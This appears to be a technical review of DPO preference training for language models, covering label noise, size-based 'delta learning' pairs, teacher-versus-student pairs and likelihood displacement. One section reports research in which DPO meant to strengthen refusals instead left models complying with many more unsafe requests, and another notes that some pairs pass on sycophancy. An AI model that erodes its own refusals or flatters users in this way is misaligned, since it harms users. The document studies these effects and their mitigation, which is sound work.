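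Switching to another company's judge is not a reliable fix. On 266 pairs with a clear majority view, Cui and colleagues' own 13-billion-parameter chat model won 64.3% of comparisons when people judged, 67.3% when GPT-4 judged and 76.1% when Claude 3 Sonnet judged. Claude also declared far fewer ties. On one test set, people called 17.6% of comparisons a tie, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for Claude.

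### What wrong labels do to DPO

Random errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction. If 20 labels in 100 are wrong, they cancel 20 of the correct ones and leave a net signal of 60. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to compensate. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

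Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive the same dependence for DPO and two related methods. They find that the number of pairs needed also depends on how clearly the student's internal representations separate the two kinds of example. If the separation is good and there are enough pairs, accuracy on new comparisons stays almost perfect until the noise gets close to 50%. If the separation is poor, accuracy starts to fall at much lower noise levels. The analysis covers only early training, while the loss is still near its starting value, so it doesn't apply to a student that trains long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

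Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained Llama models to give the preferred reply to short statements of attitude, and flipped up to half of the labels. Llama 3.1 8B tolerated more noise on the attitude whose examples it separated better. Llama 3.2 3B separated the examples less well than the 8B model on both attitudes, and noise hurt it more. A small student may therefore need cleaner labels than a larger one, although a task with two fixed replies is much simpler than chat.

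Geng and colleagues provide a more realistic example, though they weren't studying noise. They took pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model had written the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model the rejected one, then relabelled them with GPT-4o. The new labels matched the originals for 80.5% of pairs. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. Changing almost a fifth of the labels made little difference to the average, perhaps because the answers in most of those pairs were close in quality. When two generators differ clearly in ability, relabelling their answers with a judge may add little.

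Unlike random errors, systematic errors don't cancel out. If the teacher overrates long answers, a larger dataset only reinforces that bias in the student. It is also hard to check whether cleaning the data has removed such errors, because the true labels are unknown. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) therefore compares cleaning methods by evaluating the students trained on the cleaned data.

### Near-ties and methods that use the ratings

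Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated the two answers equally in about 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs. The label on such a pair is close to random, but DPO treats it like any other. DPO's loss for a pair is −log sigmoid(m), where the reward margin m is beta times how much training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so the student can always lower it by widening the margin between two equally good answers.

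The simplest way to handle near-ties is to drop pairs whose scores differ by less than some threshold. This discards the information that both answers were good or both were bad, which Nath and colleagues try to keep. Their loss has one term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, one that contrasts the two answers and one that makes the rejected answer less likely. Only the first term applies if both answers have similarly high scores, only the last if both have similarly low scores, and all three if one answer is good and the other bad. They report that the method outperformed SFT and three other preference methods on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Since the method changes several parts of the loss at once, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from its treatment of ties.

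RDPO, the method that Viano and colleagues used on SmolLM2, puts the rating gap directly into the loss:

−log sigmoid(m − (beta / beta-1) × gap)

With beta and beta-1 both at 0.1, as in the main experiments, the fraction equals 1. A tied pair then has the ordinary DPO loss, which starts at 0.69 when m is 0. For a pair with a gap of 2, the loss starts at 2.13 and falls to 0.69 only when m reaches 2. RDPO therefore trains the student harder on pairs that the teacher rated far apart, but it still trains the student to push tied answers apart.

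Their second method, ML-RDPO, does. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

−log sigmoid(m) + (gap − m)² / (2V)

V is the assumed variance of the errors in the gap, so a smaller V means more trust in the ratings. For a tied pair, the first term pushes m up and the second pulls it back to 0. At V = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the two terms balance when m is about 0.005 for a tied pair and just above 2 for a pair with a gap of 2. Because the penalty is a separate term, a developer can leave it out for pairs without ratings. With ratings for only half of the pairs, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral 7B.

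Both methods depend on how far the developer trusts the ratings. Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10% and then 30% of the pairs for an 8-billion-parameter student. RDPO's win rate fell quickly with beta-1 at 0.025, which puts a lot of weight on the ratings, but hardly changed at 0.1. Adding random noise to the ratings gave similar results. Both tests used random errors, so they don't show how RDPO would perform with a teacher that consistently overrates long answers.

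## Choosing which answers to pair

A judge can only rank the answers it receives, so the choice of generators limits what a student can learn from the rankings. Developers draw their pairs from four main sources, two of which need no judge.

| Source of pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pool of many models | A highly rated answer | A lower-rated answer to the same prompt | Once, before training |
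| Teacher against student | The teacher's | The student's own | None |
| Larger model against smaller | The larger model's | The smaller model's | None |
| Fresh student answers | The better of two answers from the current student | The worse of the two | Throughout training |

UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 use judged pools. Because many models answer each prompt, the judge has a good chance of finding a strong answer, and the dataset doesn't reflect only one model's habits. But a pool is expensive, since the developer has to run many models, some of them large, and pay for the scoring.

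### A larger model against a smaller one

In size-based pairing, two models from the same family answer every prompt, and the developer marks the larger model's answer as chosen. The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, so some of the labels are wrong.

The method is also called delta learning, after a hypothesis that Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to the hypothesis, preference training can improve the student even when the chosen answers are no better than what it already writes, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. The difference (the delta) between the answers would indicate a direction in which to change, and the student could go beyond both answers in that direction. SFT on the chosen answers should do nothing in this case, or make the student worse.

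For a first test, they removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that people rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters on the remaining answers. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the larger student's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The smaller student fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. DPO's gains are small, and the clearer result is that it avoided the losses SFT caused.

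In a second test, the 8-billion-parameter student's own answers were the chosen ones and the 3-billion-parameter model's answers were the rejected ones. The student therefore never saw a chosen answer better than it could write. DPO raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. When the researchers swapped the labels, DPO lowered the average to 63.2. The swap is a useful control because it keeps the same texts and the same loss, so the gain must have depended on which answer was marked as better. (A toy experiment that rewarded bold headings gave a much more dramatic version of the same result.)

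### The 8-billion-parameter recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace Tülu 3's judged data. They kept its prompts and its starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but generated all the answers with models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. This took about 6% of the original computation, and nothing was spent on GPT-4o. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
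|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best size-based dataset matched the judged one, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The student scored 0.4 points higher with the size-based data, which means little, especially as this was the best of three datasets. But pairs from the same two Qwen models also matched the judged data for a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with those pairs and 54.8 with OLMo 2's own.

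The generators were weak on average, but Qwen 2.5 3B beat the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2. Some of the student's improvement could therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. The student gained about 8 points on average on those seven benchmarks and 2.6 on the other four. However, Tülu 3's judged pairs produced almost the same split, so the four may be harder to improve.

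The weaker generators provide cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 76.0 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2. After DPO on pairs that preferred the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's, the student scored 79.8, so it can't have improved by imitation.

The quality of the chosen answers still mattered. Across Qwen generators of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, DPO helped more as the model writing the chosen answers approached the student's level, and then the benefit levelled off. SFT helped only when the generator was stronger than the student, but its benefit kept growing as the generator got stronger. Even so, DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones helped more than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. That seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found that SFT on a strong teacher's answers matched or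 beat the two-stage method. The results probably differ because the Tülu student had already been through SFT on answers from GPT-4o and people, while Sharma and colleagues started from pretrained models that still had a lot to gain from imitation.

Two of the 21 Qwen pairings made the student worse. Both took the chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model, with the rejected answers coming from the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. During training, the student's probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the student's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

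### Why two weak models can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each such model can be represented as a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and that of a perfect classifier. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves the student's vector, on average, in the direction of the first teacher's vector minus the second's. If the first teacher is more accurate, part of that difference points towards the perfect classifier's vector, and the rest comes from the teachers' errors.

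The student starts to improve if

(c − r)(1 − s²) > s × overlap

Here c, r and s are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the perfect arrow. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. For teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate and a student that is 80% accurate, the cosines are 0.59, 0.31 and 0.81, and the left side is about 0.10. For a student that is 95% accurate, the left side falls to about 0.007, so a more accurate student gains much less from the same two teachers.

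In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random errors rarely point in similar directions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the 80% student, even though both teachers are worse than the student.

When the argument is applied to language models, its weakest point is the assumption that errors are random. Two models from one family can differ in the same way on every prompt, for instance if the larger one always writes more. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from two fixed models improved students of 1 to 8 billion parameters less than judged pairs from many models did. Pairs based on model size can also pass on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

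### Pairs for reasoning models

Software can check the final result in mathematics, so researchers can use it to test what the difference between two answers consists of. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model that writes out its reasoning on two sets of answer pairs. The first set paired answers from two small reasoning models, with the 7-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and the 3-billion-parameter model's as rejected. The second paired correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, sorted by an answer checker. Both sets improved the student by similar amounts. SFT on the small model's answers made the student worse, as the hypothesis predicts, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers helped.

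In one experiment, a single 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers to 3,500 problems, and the answers were paired in every combination of right and wrong. The student model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training. Training it to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones raised its score to 73.0%, the best result. Pairs of two wrong answers were the least useful but still raised it to 71.9%. Even pairs that marked a wrong answer as better than a correct one improved the student's score.

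Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. This is plausible for two wrong answers, since one may use a sound method but make an arithmetic mistake while the other is nonsense. It is less plausible for the reversed pairs. If wrong answers usually contain worse reasoning, training the student to prefer them should have hurt it, as reversed labels did in the Llama experiment. Part of the gain may have come from training on this kind of text, regardless of which answer was marked as better. A run with random labels would show how large that part is.

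Widening the gap between the generators affected some skills more than others. Lee and colleagues kept the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected answers and took the chosen answers from increasingly strong models, with up to 49 billion parameters. Science and coding scores kept rising, but mathematics scores hardly changed, even though all the training problems were mathematical. A developer who tests only on the subject of the training data could easily conclude that a wider gap is useless.

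They also had a judge rate the reasoning in each answer and kept the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on the best 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. Filtering pairs this way shortens training, but training is usually a small part of the expense, and the judge still has to read every answer before the developer can discard any.

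### How Olmo 3 combined judged and size-based pairs

*Olmo 3* used size-based pairs for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, partly because a judged pool needs a varied set of generators and few open models at the time showed their reasoning. For 200,000 prompts, it took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. It filtered the chosen answers, for example to remove those in which the model identified itself as another company's product, but left the rejected answers unfiltered, on the reasoning that a mistake there might make the contrast more useful.

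An early version of the student averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered every score and brought the average down to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so SFT on a generator's answers doesn't always help, even when the generator beats the student on benchmarks. The developers suspect that Qwen3 32B's answers were still worse than the reasoning the student had already seen in SFT.

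DPO raised the average score mostly through gains in competition mathematics and coding, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. On the AIME mathematics competition, the DPO model also solved more problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts. DPO therefore did more than increase how often the student gave answers it could already find.

For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers had more generators to choose from and used both judged and size-based pairs. The judged pairs failed at first, probably for lack of contrast, and became useful only after the developers deliberately widened the gap between the two answers. They report that the two kinds of pairs then improved the model in complementary ways, which fits their different strengths. Size-based pairs have a large and dependable gap in ability, but every pair contrasts the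 same two models. Judged pairs can contrast many different models, though the gap can disappear if all the generators are good.

### Families where size is a poor label

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that size-based pairing worked with one model family but failed with another in agentic search, where a model answers a question by issuing search queries and reading the results. Pairs from the Search-R1 family raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue from 28.9 to 34.7. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. Pairs from ZeroSearch, which has models of the same two sizes (7 and 3 billion parameters), lowered the score by 1.3 points.

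ZeroSearch models learn to search using another language model that simulates the search engine. The researchers think the two sizes trained with different simulated engines, so they learned different habits and the larger wasn't simply a better version of the smaller. They saw a similar failure in another family of models that also learned without a real search engine. Using model size to label the better answer is reasonable when both models had the same training, and doubtful otherwise.

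The same work checked the labels of the seven pairings that did help. Exactly one of the two answers was correct in only 18% to 24% of pairs. Among those, the larger model was right 85% to 89% of the time in search but only about 66% of the time in mathematics. The student still improved in mathematics, even though about a third of the checkable labels there were wrong. The check can't measure how often the larger model gave the better answer in the other pairs, most of which contained two wrong answers.

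Mixing families can also work less well than using the best pairing alone. For Qwen3-8B, the best single pairing raised the average over four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2, but training on three pairings together reached only 74.9. Training a separate LoRA adapter on each pairing and then merging the three gave 79.3. A developer with data from several families should therefore test the best of them alone before pooling them all.

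### The teacher's answer against the student's own

If the teacher writes good answers, the developer can also replace the judge by marking the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's answer to the same prompt as rejected. Earlier methods such as PLaD (2024) also treated the teacher's answers as better than the student's. SODA (2026), as Cai and colleagues describe it, first runs SFT on the teacher's answers, then DPO on fixed pairs of teacher and student answers. It needs one answer from each model per prompt, and it also works with a commercial teacher that provides only text.

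Cai and colleagues tested whether it helps to train the student on its own mistakes by changing only the source of the rejected answers. As in their gibberish comparison, they used GPT-4o's programs for SFT and as the chosen answers, and failed programs as the rejected ones. The DPO stage used 24,248 programming problems, separate from those used for SFT. The table gives the share of programs that passed for the smallest student, which had 7 billion parameters, averaged over four attempts at each of 5,000 new problems.

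| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.6% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen programs | 56.3% |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 58.5% |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.4% |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 3-billion-parameter model | 57.7% |
| DPO, rejected programs from the student before SFT | 54.6% |
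| DPO, rejected programs from the student after SFT | 52.7% |

Using the student's own failures as the rejected programs made it perform worse than skipping DPO. Every smaller model was a better source of rejected programs, and the same was true for students of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the researchers also mixed its own rejected programs with those from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The pass rate rose from 59.73% with none from Llama to 63.28% with all from Llama, and more than half of that gain came from replacing the first quarter.

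DPO on the student's own failures seems to hurt mostly its reliability. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 69.9% of the problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 70.5% when the failures came from the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The two versions could solve about as many problems, but the one trained on its own failures solved them less consistently. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of the programs the student was most likely to write makes its choice among the remaining ones more erratic.

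Cai and colleagues attribute the result to how similar the two programs are. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. A weak model might write a program that returns the smallest number, which differs from the correct program on the point that matters. A student that has learned from GPT-4o is more likely to write one that finds the largest number but wrongly replaces it with zero if it is negative. Most of that program is worth keeping, and it differs from the correct one in only one detail.

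They tested this by sampling eight failed programs per problem from each generator and selecting either those the student was more likely to write or those it was less likely to write. They matched the selections for length and for the share of tests passed. Less likely programs worked better for every generator. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and the 14-billion-parameter student, the pass rate was 63.14% using less likely programs and 61.88% using more likely ones. The difference is modest, but both selections came from the same generator, so the generator's size can't be the whole explanation.

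For small students, quality is a better reason than saving GPU time for using a smaller generator. Sampling eight programs for each of the 24,248 problems took the 14-billion-parameter model 2.37 hours on an H100 GPU and the 1.5-billion one 0.53 hours. The 0.5-billion-parameter model took 1.22 hours because it wrote much longer answers. The advantage of using smaller generators was less in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter student scored 79.2% on 500 problems after extra SFT, and between 79.6% and 80.2% after DPO with smaller models' wrong answers. A developer whose student has only half a billion parameters will also struggle to find a smaller model that still writes recognisable code.

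### Fresh answers from the student

In every pair described so far, at least one answer is off-policy, meaning that another model or an earlier version of the student wrote it. On-policy answers come from the current student. In online AI feedback, the student writes two answers to each prompt during training and a judge picks the better one. The student trains on that pair, then answers the next prompts with its updated parameters. To use less compute, the developer can instead work in rounds, collecting a batch of fresh pairs, running DPO on them and starting the next round from the new model.

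Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical argument for fresh answers. It starts from the fact that the DPO loss doesn't constrain what a student does with answers outside the dataset, as the toy case with three answers illustrated. Suppose a student often tells people to leave cooked rice on the counter overnight, and no model in the pool ever does. Then no pair contains that advice, so nothing in the data directly discourages it. If the student writes the answers, the mistake will appear in proportion to how often the student makes it.

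They also work out what one training step does to an answer in the data. Its probability rises if it wins more comparisons than the student's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins fewer. At the start of DPO, the student equals the reference model and its prediction for every comparison is 50%. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons therefore gains probability until the prediction reaches 80%. An answer that always loses keeps losing probability, however good it is. This would explain why training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to the 32-billion-parameter model's did harm, since the smaller model's good answers lost every time.

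The theory treats each answer as if the student could change its probability independently. In real models these probabilities are linked, and in one experiment Kim and colleagues saw an answer similar to the chosen one become more probable along with it. The same spillover lets training improve the student's probabilities for answers that no pair contains, so off-policy data is less limited than the theory suggests. They also report experiments in which training in rounds with AI feedback did better, but their argument favours any data that covers what the student might write and contains plenty of good answers, whether or not the student wrote them. A weak student may not provide the good answers.

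Fresh verdicts are also expensive. At Tülu 3's price of just under 4 cents per prompt, five rounds over 60,000 prompts would cost about $11,000, though comparing only two answers should cost less. Another student can't make full use of the verdicts, because they concern answers it might never write. The verdicts are also less reliable because the gaps between one student's answers are small.

### Where the findings can both hold

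Smaller models' failures can be better rejected answers than the student's own, but on-policy data can still be useful. Cai and colleagues tested the student's own answers only as rejected answers. GPT-4o always wrote the chosen program, and the set of student failures was fixed before DPO began. In online feedback, the student writes both answers, and new pairs reflect changes in the student during training. Making the student more likely to write a good answer that it already writes sometimes is a different task from teaching it to replace a near miss with GPT-4o's solution.

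The choice also depends on the kind of fault. A near miss in a program is mostly correct, so lowering its probability gains little. But if a chat student refuses harmless questions or repeats itself, the fault appears in its own answers and may not appear in a smaller model's. Cai and colleagues cite *SimpleMix*, a 2025 study of mixing the two kinds of data, as showing that the effects depend on the task. It seems reasonable to use other models' answers to teach general ability and the student's own to correct its particular habits.

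A second apparent conflict is over how much the quality of the chosen answer matters. According to Cai and colleagues, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that it often matters more than the contrast between the two answers or the addition of on-policy data. In delta learning, however, weak chosen answers did as well as strong ones. The Qwen experiments found both effects. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the chosen answers from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters raised the student's gain from 2.1 points to 6.2, but improvements beyond the student's own level did little. Better chosen answers probably still help a student that has had little SFT, while one that has already learned from strong models may depend more on the contrast.

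The programming results fit this too. Every chosen program was correct and came from GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show how much the chosen answer matters. But changing only the rejected answers can change a 7-billion-parameter student's score by almost 6 points.

In most of the successful experiments, the chosen answers were about as good as the student's or better, and the rejected answers were clearly worse than the student's. The student's own failures worked poorly as rejected answers in programming, as did answers from Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model for an 8-billion-parameter student. A developer can check this before training by running the student and the two models that generate the answers on the same benchmark. If the model generating the rejected answers scores close to the student or above it, a weaker one is probably a better choice. The check takes a few hours of GPU time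 and also shows whether the larger model in a family is better at the task.

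## The DPO objective and why the chosen answer can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how the student's probability of the chosen answer changes compared with its probability of the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall even as the student becomes less likely to write the chosen answer.

### From the restrained objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence. For a single prompt, let P(y) be the student's probability of answer y and Q(y) the reference model's. The objective is then the average, over the answers that the student writes, of

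r(y) − beta × log(P(y) / Q(y))

If the reward r of every answer were known, the best possible student would be

B(y) = Q(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Z is the sum of Q(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that B is the best student, solve the equation for the reward:

r(y) = beta × log(B(y) / Q(y)) + beta × log Z

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

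beta × log Z − beta × KL(P ‖ B)

The student does not affect the first term. The divergence is 0 when P equals B and positive otherwise, so the best student is the one for which P equals B.

The best student is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the two answers about freezing rice have rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The best student gives the better answer a probability of 0.73 if beta is 1, 0.88 if beta is 0.5, and more than 0.9999 if beta is 0.1. When beta is smaller, a small difference in reward can outweigh the reference model's probabilities.

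Nobody can compute B directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1500 possible texts of 300 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so the term beta × log Z cancels. That leaves a formula for the preference labels that contains B and Q but no reward. DPO puts the student P in the place of B and trains it to make the observed labels probable. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(m), with

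m = beta × log(P(chosen) / Q(chosen)) − beta × log(P(rejected) / Q(rejected))

The two terms are the implicit rewards of the answers, and m is the reward margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant added to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt. Adding this constant doesn't change how those answers compare or which student model is best.

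### What one training step does

Each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with a weight of beta × sigmoid(−m). The sigmoid is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, rises to 0.95 when m is −3, and falls to 0.05 when m is 3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the student ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the student's output degenerated, and one of its summaries was little more than the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

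The two pushes act on the same parameters, so they interfere. Let u and v be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fastest. A small step along u − v changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to u·u − u·v and the rejected one in proportion to u·v − v·v, where the dot product measures how closely two directions align.

If u is (2, 1) and v is (3, 1), the chosen answer changes by 5 − 7 = −2 and the rejected answer by 7 − 10 = −3. The margin grows, as it should, but both answers become less likely. This happens because u and v are so similar that making the rejected answer less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

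### A worked example

The table shows the loss in four situations with beta set to 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default. A log-ratio is the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the reference model's.

| Change since the start of training | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
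| Both down | −10 | −40 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Chosen up, rejected unchanged | +30 | 0 | 3 | 0.049 |

When the log-ratios are −10 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, the loss is about a tenth of what it is at +2 and −3, even though the chosen answer has become about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely. The loss is the same when the log-ratios are +30 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one.

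Lowering the rejected answer's probability is also an easier way to reduce the loss than raising the chosen answer's. No probability can exceed 1, so a chosen answer that starts at 10^−29 can gain at most about 67 in log-probability, while the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected answer therefore tends to dominate training.

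A 22,000-fold fall in the chosen answer's probability may be minor if it is spread over many tokens. In a 300-token answer, it lowers the average token's probability from 0.80 to 0.77. But the whole fall could also occur at the answer's key word, whose probability would drop from 0.5 to about 0.00002, and the student would almost never write that word.

### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as training reduces the loss. Since the student's probabilities must add up to 1, other answers become more likely. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

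They demonstrated both kinds with one-word answers to prompts that gave a statement to agree or disagree with. Each DPO run used a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was benign because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. These figures are averages over ten runs, and the second figure in each pair is from the point in training where the probability was lowest.

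Their explanation starts from the vector that a model stores for each token. The model scores a possible next token by comparing that token's vector with its own internal state, and training moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. As a toy example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions, agreement and informality, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No". A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

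For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let a be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and b the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is a·b − a·a, which has the same form as the calculation with u and v. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

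Tests of the CHES score on UltraFeedback ran DPO on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The chosen answers' probability fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. A developer can compute CHES with one pass of the model over the dataset, which takes much less compute than a trial training run.

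Similarity may also partly explain why a student's own near misses made poor rejected answers in Cai and colleagues' programming experiments. This is a guess, because they didn't measure displacement.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several rival explanations for this displacement: the initial SFT model, training on many examples with limited model capacity, and the "squeezing effect". Razin and colleagues show that neither a large dataset nor prior SFT is necessary, since displacement also occurred with a single prompt and in models that had skipped SFT. Either could still make it worse.

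*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the squeezing effect as a loss of probability from every answer except the one the model is already most confident in. It happens because of the softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities. When training pushes one token down, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a step of size 1 pushes the last one down. The new probabilities are about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The middle token has lost more than a quarter of its probability without appearing in any label. If it begins the chosen answer, the upward push must first make up that loss before the answer becomes more likely than it was.

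### When training on refusals made a model comply

Displacement is most obviously harmful when the opposite of the chosen answer is dangerous. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

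Both students already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts. No pair had a compliant answer chosen over a refusal, and the training had no other goal that might have competed with refusing.

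Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Another dataset needed no filtering, and its chosen answers became more likely during training. Its answers came from a varied set of models, and people had labelled them.

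Most pairs with low scores contained one refusal and one non-refusal. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by using the judge's labels to discard pairs whose answers are both the same type. That would be harder for general chat, where answers don't fall into two obvious types. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general chat, given how often DPO improves chat models.

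### When a fall is expected

*From r to Q* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect the chosen answers to become less likely. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log-ratio of the student's probability to the reference's is exactly −KL(reference ‖ student), which is 0 at the start and negative once the student's probabilities change. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so the reference model has learned to write answers like them, and the average log-ratio of the chosen answers should fall too.

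In the earlier example of a divergence, the reference model gave two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, and their average is −0.51. The average falls even if the answer that gained probability is much better, because subtracting 0.4 from a probability of 0.5 lowers its logarithm more than adding 0.4 raises it. After SFT, the student spreads its probability over good and mediocre chosen answers. To improve, it has to raise the probability of some of them and lower that of others.

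Experiments with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts fit this account. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined when SFT preceded DPO, but the chosen summaries' implicit reward stayed above 0 without SFT.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers get worse as the chosen answers become less likely. Win rates rose and then dropped as this likelihood fell, the same pattern they found as the model moved away from the reference model overall. They conclude that, in the usual setup, the likelihood has to fall somewhat for the model to improve.

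So a falling chosen log-probability isn't enough reason to stop a run. But the argument doesn't predict where the probability will go, and it can't explain why displacement occurred in models without SFT. It also applies only if the reference model writes answers much like the chosen ones, which a student trained on a large teacher's answers may not do.

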